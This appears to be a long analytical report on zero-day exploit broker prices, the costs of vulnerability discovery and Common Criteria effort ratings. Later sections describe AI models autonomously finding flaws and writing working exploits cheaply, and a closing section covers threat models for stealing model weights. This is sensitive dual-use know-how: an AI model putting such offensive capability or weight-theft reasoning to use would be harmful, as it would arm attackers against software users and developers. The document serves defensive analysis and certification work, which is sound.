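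Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* reports that Zerodium raised its top iOS price from $1.5 million to $2 million in January 2019. That September, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for Android, the first time it had paid more for Android than for iOS.

Security Affairs reports that another broker, Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $3 million for a zero-click exploit on either iOS or Android in 2019. In 2024 Crowdfense announced a $30 million programme. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists its new prices as $5 million to $7 million for iOS and up to $5 million for Android.

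| Date | Broker | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $150,000 or $500,000 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | see below |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |
| early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |

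The figures for early 2026 come from *Edge Under Siege*, a report by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security arm. They match the 2024 prices, which could mean that market prices had not changed or that Crowdfense had not updated its list. Wikipedia's *Zerodium* describes Crowdfense's former competitor as defunct since 2025. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to richer rivals and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of an exploit.

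TrendAI also reproduces an archived price list from Nvwa, a Chinese programme that was buying vulnerabilities in 2020. According to TrendAI, exploits for edge devices (routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation to the Internet) were much cheaper on that list than exploits for users' own devices. Recent regulations have pushed most Chinese programmes out of public view, so outsiders cannot check whether the difference has lasted.

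### Offers are not sales

The argument for using these prices as a measure of security is that exploits for harder targets take more work, so brokers have to offer more for them. A researcher will not spend a year on an exploit unless somebody pays enough to cover the year. If a broker offers $2.5 million for an exploit against one phone and $2 million for an exploit against another, the first phone should be harder to break.

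This assumes that researchers receive something close to the listed price. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker founded in 2021, raised its offer for a full chain from $200,000 to $20 million "due to high demand on the market", although phones had not become a hundred times harder to break. A broker pays nothing for an offer that nobody accepts, and this one brought Operation Zero a good deal of publicity.

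The compilation also records a real sale to Operation Zero. Peter Williams, a former general manager at the US exploit developer Trenchant, stole eight of its exploits and sold them to the Russian firm for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. The compilation concludes that the $20 million offer was more than 120 times the real price. But the eight exploits may not have been full chains against phones, and a thief selling his employer's secrets is in a poor position to bargain. The price he got therefore has little to do with how much work the exploits took.

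Hacking Team's purchases are better evidence, because the sellers were ordinary suppliers. According to the compilation, the company paid $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit that the seller first priced at $150,000. Tsyrklevich warns against reading too much into such differences, because sellers have a reason to state high prices, brokers sell both good and bad exploits, and a buyer may negotiate badly.

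Published figures can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive argued in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists stated. One firm told Ablon and Bogart (2017), for their RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's. Part of that gap may be the difference between what a broker pays a researcher and what a customer pays for the finished product. But Ablon and Bogart also heard that people in the trade often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them, hoping to raise market prices. Such claims are hard to check outside court cases and leaks. The brokers and other insiders interviewed for the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* spoke anonymously.

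### The same exploit at different prices

Even confirmed sales can be hard to compare, because buyers may offer very different amounts for an exploit that took the same work to make. The compilation describes a Linux exploit that the researcher Charlie Miller sold in 2007. One US agency offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency offered $10,000.

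Exclusive rights also raise the price, because the seller gives up every other sale and any bug bounty. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit for a Fortinet product, or about $60,000 for exclusive rights to the same exploit. Hacking Team paid about $40,000 for each of three Flash exploits without getting exclusive rights, so a list of exclusive prices would make Flash look harder to break than those sales do.

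Buyers' needs differ too. The US National Security Agency wants exploits it can use covertly for years, and it has its own specialists to develop them. As Lawfare explains, the agency is reluctant to share them with others that might use them up on less important operations. A police force that needs to open one phone this month may therefore have to pay an outside firm. In 2016 the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth $900,000 for a way into the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. Ablon and Bogart suspected that the urgency had raised the price.

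Customers may also want different parts of an attack. *Selling 0 Days To Governments And Offensive Security Companies* (Shwartz, 2019) lists information leaks, ways around particular defences, and support for new software versions as separate goods. A quoted price for "an iPhone exploit" may cover any of these.

### Separating supply from demand

Even if every exploit for a phone were sold once, on identical terms and at a publicly known price, the price would still depend on the buyers as well as on how hard the phone is to exploit.

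Let the cheapest exploit cost k to make, and let each further one cost m more, because the easiest finds and most efficient researchers come first. The keenest buyer will pay v, and each further buyer will pay w less. The market settles where the cost of the last exploit equals what its buyer will pay. The number sold is then

n = (v − k)/(m + w),

and the price is

P = (wk + mv)/(m + w).

The price is a weighted average of k, which measures how hard the phone is to break, and v, which measures how much somebody wants to break it. The following example is invented, with amounts in millions of dollars and w = 0.1 throughout.

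| Case | k | v | m | Exploits sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 15 | 2.0 |
| The phone becomes harder to break | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Buyers become keener | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| More researchers take up the work | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.5 |

A price of $2.5 million could mean that the phone is harder to break or that demand for exploits for it is higher. The two cases differ only in the number of exploits sold, which brokers keep secret. In the last row the list price falls by a quarter, which would suggest that the phone had become less secure. But Schechter's cost to break has not changed, because the cheapest exploit still costs $500,000 to make.

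In real markets, a researcher may know only one broker, who can then hold the price close to the researcher's costs. A researcher with the only working exploit can push the price close to what the buyer is willing to pay. The price depends on who has more alternatives, and two brokers may offer very different amounts for the same exploit.

### What an exploit costs to make

One way around this problem is to measure directly how long exploits take to develop. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits that a private research group, which they call BUSBY, had developed or acquired between 2002 and 2016. Once BUSBY's researchers had found an exploitable vulnerability, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. They finished 71 per cent of the exploits within a month, but the slowest took 955 days.

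The records did not include the time spent searching, so Ablon and Bogart asked other teams, whose answers averaged about a month. They assumed a salary of $150,000 and added 40 per cent for the employer's other costs, which comes to about $805 per working day. A month of searching and 22 days of development contain about 37 working days, so the labour costs

37.2 × $805 ≈ $30,000.

They found that most government buyers paid $50,000 to $100,000 for an exploit, with some paying up to $300,000, and concluded that most of the price came from the exploit's value and scarcity rather than from labour. They acknowledged that the $30,000 leaves out unsuccessful searches, but this omission matters more than they allowed. Another team told them that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year. At $210,000 a year per researcher, that is $52,500 per exploit, including the time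 spent on searches that found nothing, which makes labour at least half of a typical price. These are rough averages from before 2017, when a full chain against a phone was already unusual, so applying them to a $5 million exploit would be risky.

An exploit's price also depends on how long it will last, so two exploits that were equally hard to write can differ in price. The vulnerabilities in BUSBY's exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before someone else found and disclosed them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. If an exploit earns its owner $100,000 a year until somebody discloses the flaw, an expected life of 6.9 years makes it worth about $690,000. The exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, though there were only a handful of them. An exploit with that expected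 life and the same yearly income would be worth $140,000.

Buyers can't easily predict which exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart compared vulnerabilities by type, platform and whether the source code was public, and found no characteristic that reliably indicated a long life, though their sample was small. This may be why Hacking Team paid for its first Flash exploit in three monthly instalments, which would let it stop paying if a patch came out.

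In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities that BUSBY still held. Ozment found that several people reported the same Microsoft flaw at a similar rate, though over a shorter period. Ablon and Bogart noted that so little overlap could mean that vulnerabilities are plentiful or that each is very hard to find. These explanations have opposite implications for security, and prices can't be used to tell which is right, because exploits can be scarce when there are too few researchers as well as when there are too few flaws.

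### When Android overtook the iPhone

The September 2019 reversal is a good test because one broker changed its prices for two platforms on the same day and its chief executive explained why. These were the main changes.

| Zerodium exploit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Android, zero-click with persistence | no listed price | $2.5 million |
| iOS, zero-click with persistence | $2 million | $2 million |
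| iOS, one-click | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp, zero-click, without persistence | $1 million | $1.5 million |

The missing Android price comes from Goodin (2019), who reported that Zerodium's previous overview did not mention Android and that the firm had paid for Android exploits case by case. The compilation, however, lists $2 million for Android in January 2019. Either way, the reversal did not come from a fall in the price of zero-click iPhone attacks. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the security team for the EU's institutions, states that this price fell by $500,000, but 9to5Mac (2019) reported that the fall was in the price of one-click attacks.

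Bekrar gave two explanations. One was a glut of iPhone exploits. He told Vice that many researchers had started working on iOS full time, and that there were "so many iOS exploits that we're starting to refuse some of them." The other was that Android had become harder to break. *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive* (Paganini, 2019) reports that he credited the security teams at Google and Samsung. CERT-EU thought the release of Android 10 that month had probably contributed too.

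The evidence for a glut is somewhat stronger. Zerodium's refusals are evidence about quantity, which is needed to separate supply from demand in the model. The director of Crowdfense agreed that more iOS chains were on the market, but he added that not all of them were good enough for intelligence work, according to AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities*. Both companies bought exploits, however, so they had an incentive to tell sellers that the market was flooded in order to pay them less.

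The glut also does not easily explain some of the prices. Bekrar said that most of the surplus consisted of attacks through Safari and iMessage, yet on the same day Zerodium raised its price for a zero-click iMessage attack by half. Perhaps the surplus iMessage attacks were of poor quality or needed a click. Demand may also have risen, which is how Paganini explains the higher price for WhatsApp.

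A high price can itself cause a glut of exploits. Zerodium raised its iPhone prices in January 2019, and Schneier's post quotes the view that the increase reflected growing demand and targets that were harder to compromise. By September, Bekrar was saying that researchers had "absolutely destroyed" iOS security. The higher prices may have drawn in some of the researchers who found the extra exploits.

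The evidence that Android had become harder to break comes from Bekrar and the price he set. AppleInsider reports that he also blamed fragmentation, meaning that Android runs in many versions on many different phones. Fragmentation makes it expensive to write one exploit that works on all of them, but it gives little protection to someone whose attacker knows which phone she carries.

So the reversal is reasonable evidence that iPhone exploits had become easier to buy, but it did not establish that an Android phone took more work to break than an iPhone. A journalist worried about a government with a budget for exploits may care more about how easy they are to buy, because the government can buy one instead of developing it.

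### Vendors' own top rewards

Comparing a broker's price with the vendor's reward for the same product might seem to cancel out some of these problems. The 2019 Google figure comes from CERT-EU, and the 2016 Apple figure comes from Ablon and Bogart. The compilation lists Apple's more recent reward as $2 million without a source, so that row is less certain.

| Product | Vendor's top reward | Broker's top offer | Ratio |
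|---|---|---|---|
| iOS, 2016 | $200,000 | $1.5 million (Zerodium) | 7.5 |
| Android, 2019 | $200,000 | $2.5 million (Zerodium) | 12.5 |
| iOS, 2026 | $2 million | $5–7 million (Crowdfense) | 2.5–3.5 |
| Android, 2026 | $1.5 million | $5 million (Crowdfense) | 3.3 |
| Sophos products | $80,000 (2025) | $100,000 (Crowdfense, 2026) | 1.25 |

The gap between broker prices and vendor rewards for phone exploits has narrowed a great deal, mainly because vendors raised their rewards. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate that government and criminal buyers pay about ten times as much as vendors, largely because they want a reliable working exploit, while vendors often want only the details of the flaw. Some researchers will also accept less from a vendor because they can take public credit for the flaw and know that nobody will use it to spy on people.

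TrendAI makes a similar comparison with Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking fully patched products. It says Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone, but only two to five times the prize for a small-office router. The router range is too narrow by TrendAI's own figures, since $50,000 is almost 17 times the smallest router prize of $3,000. The phone ratio is still larger, but the ratio of a secret exploit's price to a contest prize doesn't measure the security of either product.

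### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing one product's prices over time is the weakest comparison, because the buyers, their budgets and the number of researchers change too, and brokers enter and leave the market. The compilation cites an academic estimate that brokers' published prices have risen by about 44 per cent a year. Some of that must reflect better defences, since attacking a modern phone usually requires combining several vulnerabilities. But Operation Zero's increase shows that prices can also rise for non-technical reasons.

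Comparing two platforms on one broker's price list is better, because the broker, the date and usually the terms are the same. Demand for the two can still differ, and small price gaps are weak evidence about security. In 2019 Zerodium paid more for Android exploits than for iOS exploits, while Crowdfense paid the same for both. By 2024 Crowdfense was paying more for iOS. This doesn't show that the two platforms had changed places in security, because the brokers may have had different customers.

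Very large price gaps are harder to dismiss. In early 2026 Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet device remotely, and at least $5 million for an iPhone exploit. Exploits for edge devices like Cisco's and Fortinet's may be cheaper because they are easier to make. TrendAI argues instead that they are underpriced, because spies have used a single one against hundreds of organisations. But when many people can supply something, competition pushes its price down towards its cost, however useful it is. A later RAND study found that vulnerabilities in enterprise IT infrastructure had lasted longer on average than those in other software, and inferred that exploits for that infrastructure cost less to develop. Low demand is a possible explanation but a poor one, because government hackers attack these devices so often.

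Completed sales can also support an upper bound on the cost of breaking a system, as Schechter described. Hacking Team's purchases suggest that at least one researcher could break Flash for less than about $40,000, unless he was selling at a loss or to several customers. Operation Zero's $20 million offer doesn't establish an upper bound on the cost of breaking a phone, and nobody has shown that the company ever paid that much.

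## What automated vulnerability discovery does to effort ratings

In 2026, figures appeared for what a company actually spent on computing while an AI model searched real software for flaws, which are more useful than a broker's offer. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the costs of several of the model's searches. The ratings in the earlier sections are mostly based on how difficult attacks are for humans, so cheap automated searching could make many of them too high.

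### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

The researchers ran each copy of the model in a container with the program and its source code but no Internet connection. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked for a security vulnerability. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same flaw, they had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, then gave each copy a different file. A final copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

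About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary network connections.

The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which run would succeed. Schechter's cost to break includes the failed runs, so at about $20 a run and one success in a thousand runs, it is about $20,000. A single success gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.0025 to 0.56 per cent, which puts the expected cost between $3,600 and $800,000. Even this interval treats the runs as repeated attempts at the same task, although they examined different files.

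The $50 figure is roughly what the search costs someone who already knows which file to examine. Attackers can learn which file from a published patch.

None of these figures includes salaries, the contractors who checked the reports by hand, or the cost of training the model.

### Why a crash is not a takeover

The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, which could be serious for a firewall, but it doesn't let them read its files or run their own programs on it. The search therefore puts an upper bound of roughly $20,000 on the cost of crashing OpenBSD, but none on the cost of taking it over. It doesn't put a strong lower bound on that cost either. After a thousand runs without a takeover, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, and at that rate a takeover would cost about $6,700.

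The search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, had a similar result. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found, among other things, a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

O'Donoghue (2026) notes in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that most vulnerabilities turn out not to be exploitable, and that triggering one will likely cause a crash. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure devices.

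### From a flaw to a working exploit

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The best-known evidence comes from a test on the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised page, so none of these exploits would have taken over a user's computer by itself.

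Nearly all of the 181 successes also relied on the same two bugs, according to Anthropic's system card (the document that reports a model's test results), as quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Without those two bugs, the success rate fell from 72.4 per cent to 4.4 per cent. This is the same problem as with the nine Chalmers students who all broke in the same way. The post concludes that Mythos Preview is hardly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model from the same company.

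A later experiment makes that conclusion hard to defend. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on recently repaired flaws, which attackers can locate by comparing the old and new versions of the software. For 18 Firefox repairs, the models received the changed source code. For 21 repairs to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, they had only the compiled programs, Microsoft's short public notices and standard analysis tools. Each model had three tries at each flaw. A Windows takeover counted only if the exploit also gave an ordinary user full control of a fresh machine.

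| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, flaws triggered (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows, flaws triggered (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows, full takeovers | 0 | 8 |

Sonnet 4.6 produced one Firefox exploit and no Windows takeover. The eight Firefox exploits used different flaws, so the result doesn't depend on luck with two flaws, although the test again excluded the rest of the browser.

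The Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each. The eight takeovers cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, roughly 16 times as much as a crash. The median exploit in Ablon and Bogart's records cost about $12,600 in labour, but those exploits had to satisfy paying customers, and Mythos Preview started with a patch that showed where the flaw was.

Microsoft publishes its own effort rating, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14, which doesn't contradict the ratings because a crash is not an exploit. But it also took over the machine through a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues observe that the ratings are calibrated to human researchers.

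### What outsiders have found

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, including in simulated attacks with many steps, and found it a step up from earlier models, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity body, agreed that the model was probably a step up, subject to an independent European second opinion.

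These assessments support the direction of change but don't verify Anthropic's costs. There is also reason for caution because curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities reported from a Mythos scan. Anthropic had better results with the contractors it hired to check 198 reports, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. Maintainers may be stricter than contractors about what counts as a vulnerability.

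Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported in June that some open-source models were finding bugs at a similar level to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a competing model from OpenAI. The models in the June tests differed much more in their ability to write exploits, which is harder than finding bugs.

### One attack, scored twice

Suppose a company sells a program that anyone can download. Using public information and an ordinary computer, an expert works on it for two months, finds a flaw and writes an exploit. The general table in Common Criteria assigns 7 points for two months and 6 for an expert.

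Suppose a layman asks a model to find the flaw and write the exploit, and has both the next morning. The elapsed time is less than a day, so it scores 0, and a layman's expertise also scores 0. The equipment score depends on who can use the model. If anyone can buy access, the model is standard equipment and scores 0. If only a few organisations can use it, it resembles bespoke equipment and scores 7.

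| Factor | Expert, two months | Layman overnight, public model | Layman overnight, restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Levels met | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | none | none |

The program would have met AVA_VAN.2 despite the expert's attack, and it meets no level after the layman's. The program itself hasn't changed.

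Restricting access to the model can't earn the program a rating by itself, because equipment scores at most 9 points and the Basic band runs up to 9. The restriction matters only when another factor adds points. If the attack also required a document that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement (3 points), the expert's attack would score 16 and the program would meet AVA_VAN.3. The layman's attack would score 10 with a restricted model, enough for AVA_VAN.2, but only 3 with a public one, too few for any level.

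Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. But an engineer at an AI company may count as proficient rather than as a layman, which would add 3 points to the rating, and a real layman might not do as well. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how many engineers tried and failed.

### Expertise, equipment or time

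An evaluator could argue that the model supplies expertise, so the overnight attack should score 6 for an expert. ENISA expects experts, but not proficient attackers, to innovate and adapt, and Mythos Preview's work meets that standard. Carlini and colleagues write that the model combined well-known techniques in new ways, and that most human attackers also reuse known kinds of flaw.

The objection to this scoring is that the expertise row is supposed to reflect how few people can carry out the attack. Training an expert takes years, but a company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and anyone with access can use its skill. The model is therefore more like a machine that attackers can rent, so it makes more sense to score the person's own skill under expertise and the difficulty of getting access under equipment. An evaluator who gave 6 points for expertise and 7 for a restricted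 model would bring the total back to 13, but only by counting the same obstacle twice.

O'Donoghue's slides instead list "Agentic AI (new topic)" under time. They also divide expertise into general skill in analysing software and experience with a particular kind of product. The division is useful because there is much stronger evidence that models supply general skill than that they could replace Roche's years of experience with one chip maker's library.

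The general table has no row for money. Under the smartcard table's price limits, a $2,000 Windows exploit would count as standard equipment and the $20,000 search of OpenBSD as specialised. However, those limits are meant for machines that an attacker buys.

A model can also reduce the points an attack scores for needing inside knowledge. Anthropic's testers gave Mythos Preview compiled programs without their source code, had it reconstruct plausible source code, and then had it search both the reconstruction and the compiled program for flaws. If that works reliably, a developer gains less by keeping the source code secret.

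Automated vulnerability discovery lowers effort ratings less for physical attacks than for attacks on downloadable software. In the laser attack on a smartcard from the section on Common Criteria, 13 of the 22 points came from time and expertise. The other 9 came from the laser workstation and the confidential document, and automating the analysis doesn't remove the need for a laser. ENISA's definition of expertise also includes the ability to operate the equipment, which a layman doesn't get from a chatbot. Attacks on downloadable software get most of their points from time and expertise, so their ratings have almost none of this protection.

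### Limited release and old certificates

About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, received access to Mythos Preview at first. Evaluators must rate an attack as if outsiders had carried it out, so restricted access to a tool should count as an obstacle. That obstacle may disappear long before the product is retired, and a rating that relies on it could become invalid as soon as somebody releases a comparable model. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving out points for the restriction, or by reporting the total with and without them.

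Certificates that laboratories issued before these models existed are a larger problem. Suppose an expert would need four months to find and exploit a flaw in a product, which scores 13 + 6 = 19 points. This score is in the Moderate band, so under the Swedish rule a laboratory evaluating the product at AVA_VAN.2 would not have to report the flaw. If a model later finds and exploits the flaw overnight, the score falls to 0. Reporting flaws in the next band made sense when attacks became easier gradually, but automated searching can lower a score by several bands at once.

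Effort ratings also score attacks that combine several vulnerabilities poorly. O'Donoghue describes a published attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone chip that used four vulnerabilities. Each would earn only 6 to 8 points for identification on the smartcard table, and he says the method doesn't really consider multi-part attacks. ENISA scores the whole path once, so a second vulnerability that requires no new skill or equipment adds only time. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview has combined two, three and sometimes four Linux vulnerabilities without help. Developers who rely on several layers of defence therefore earn most of their extra points for time, the factor that automation reduces most.

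### What certification bodies have said

Certification bodies discussed AI at ICCC (2026), the yearly Common Criteria conference. The agenda lists Tiziano Inzerilli, who coordinates Italy's certification body, as the leader of a panel on AI. The panel's abstract, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is changing, but proposes no new point values.

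Cavarretta and Orazi, Inzerilli's colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, argue in *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026) that patches protect products less than they used to, because attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions within minutes. The June tests partly support this. Mythos Preview triggered its first Firefox flaw in about 12 minutes and its first Windows flaw in 31, but a complete exploit took between about an hour and half a day. Cavarretta and Orazi also warn that developers now use AI to build products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of an ordinary evaluation.

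Malacario, another officer of the agency, asks in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) whether it still makes sense to certify products as before, and favours adapting the process over replacing it. The head of BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency and certification body, expected "upheavals" in how people deal with vulnerabilities, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*. She was responding to the Mythos announcement and did not discuss attack ratings.

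The laboratories may have trouble using the tools. Dan O'Loughlin of the chip maker Qualcomm points out in ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026) that the security rules for sites handling the most sensitive design information effectively prohibit cloud services and advanced AI tools. Evaluators working towards AVA_VAN.5 need those tools, and attackers face no such restrictions. Qualcomm would benefit from looser rules, but the problem is real, because an evaluator who can't run a model has to guess how much time it would save an attacker. Running an open model on the laboratory's own computers may solve this, if open models are good enough.

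Laboratories also have to produce results that others can reproduce, a requirement the German laboratory TÜVIT raises in ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026). If each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, a second laboratory making a thousand runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Some flaws can be triggered much more reliably. In the June tests, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 Firefox flaws in all 50 attempts.

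The points table could account for some of this without a new edition, since the manual already lets evaluators adjust the values for particular technologies. An evaluator could assume that every attacker on a software product has the best model on sale, run that model on the product, and report its name, the date and the amount spent. At the labour costs that Ablon and Bogart used, a laboratory's three person-months cost about $52,500, so a search like the one on OpenBSD would add less than 40 per cent to that cost. The result would still go out of date with the next model, but readers could tell this from the reported name and date.

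### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken some defences more than others. Some work mainly because getting past them is tedious, and a model can do tedious work quickly and in many copies. Others are hard barriers, which an attacker can't get past by patience alone. Their examples are randomising where the kernel sits in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know what he is overwriting, and making sure that memory is never both writable and executable.

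If a defence adds ten steps to an attack, and each step takes an expert two days but a model half an hour, the model cuts the delay from four working weeks to five hours. If the defence instead makes the attack depend on a second flaw that the product doesn't contain, a thousand times as much work achieves nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about mechanisms that give an attacker nothing to guess.

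Some evidence supports the distinction. Mythos Preview found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in software that isolates cloud customers from one another.

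But the same article shows how a hard barrier can become a tedious one. In Linux, the model got around the kernel's random placement by finding another flaw that revealed its location. Randomisation is therefore a hard barrier only in products that have no such flaw, and cheap searching makes one easier to find. To judge how hard the barrier is, an owner would have to know how many flaws remain, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

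A barrier must also cover the code that contains the flaw. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD, and within several hours had written an exploit that gave an attacker on the Internet complete control of a server. FreeBSD has a protection against that kind of attack, but it didn't cover the flawed code. Carlini and colleagues might have judged the flaw harmless from reading the code alone. An evaluator could have made the same mistake, so trying to write an exploit is useful to evaluators as well as attackers.

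Cryptography has the clearest hard barriers. Making an attacker a thousand times faster takes only about ten bits off a 128-bit key, and the remaining search is still infeasible. But a model could help find a better attack. A summary published alongside the post by Xiao and colleagues reports that Claude helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher, which remains unbroken.

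### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can also use models, possibly before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compare models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way to find flaws before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before comparable models became widely available. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* describes a race over how fast people adopt the tools, and reports that CERT-EU has built its own automated system for testing networks.

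Defenders benefit when attackers use similar models. Suppose a model can find 40 flaws in a program at an average cost of $500 each. If the developer runs it first and repairs 36 of them, an attacker with the same model can find only the remaining four, at about $5,000 each. This advantage shrinks if the attacker has a better model, which can find flaws that the developer's model missed. In September, a newer Anthropic service found a serious flaw in curl code that the Mythos scan had passed.

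Finding flaws first also helps only if the repairs reach users. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Even finished repairs take time to arrive. For the Firefox flaws in the June tests, a median of 19 days passed between the repair becoming public and the new version coming out. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a repair to 90 per cent of their computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. By comparison, Mythos Preview's longest Windows takeover took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios.

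Xiao and colleagues recommend faster updates, but they consider reducing the number of flaws a more lasting remedy, for example by rewriting important components in languages that prevent common memory errors. Designers of new products can do this, but it doesn't help security chips already in use, whose libraries usually can't be updated, or medical devices and industrial controllers that can be updated only during rare maintenance periods. For those products, an attack rating from before 2026 may already be too high, and the makers can't restore the rated level of resistance by finding the flaws first.

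## Rating the safeguards on AI systems by the effort needed to defeat them

The overnight attack in the previous section scored 7 points for equipment on the condition that only a few organisations could use the model. An outsider might get the same harmful help by stealing the model or by using the developer's public service. Safeguards are the measures that prevent either. Developers and government testers have begun to rate them by the attacker they should stop or the effort needed to defeat them. The older ratings carry over fairly directly because the developer is trying to keep out an attacker from outside the system.

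### Security levels for model weights

A language model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor requests, block them or fix a weakness. In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, reports that the team identified 38 ways to attack. The team also divided attackers into classes by "operational capacity", from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and estimated which attacks each class could carry out.

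Each level corresponds to the attacker that a developer should be able to stop. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI-security non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker describes Security Level 1 as protection against amateurs, Level 3 as protection against crime syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 as protection for a state's priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers at the top level as having expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

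Common Criteria also starts by choosing an attacker, but its laboratories then test the product by attacking it. Nobody can fully test Level 5 this way, because testers can buy equipment such as lasers but can't use techniques that only an intelligence agency knows. Level 5 therefore requires security that "could plausibly thwart" such attackers, and experts have to judge whether a system meets that requirement.

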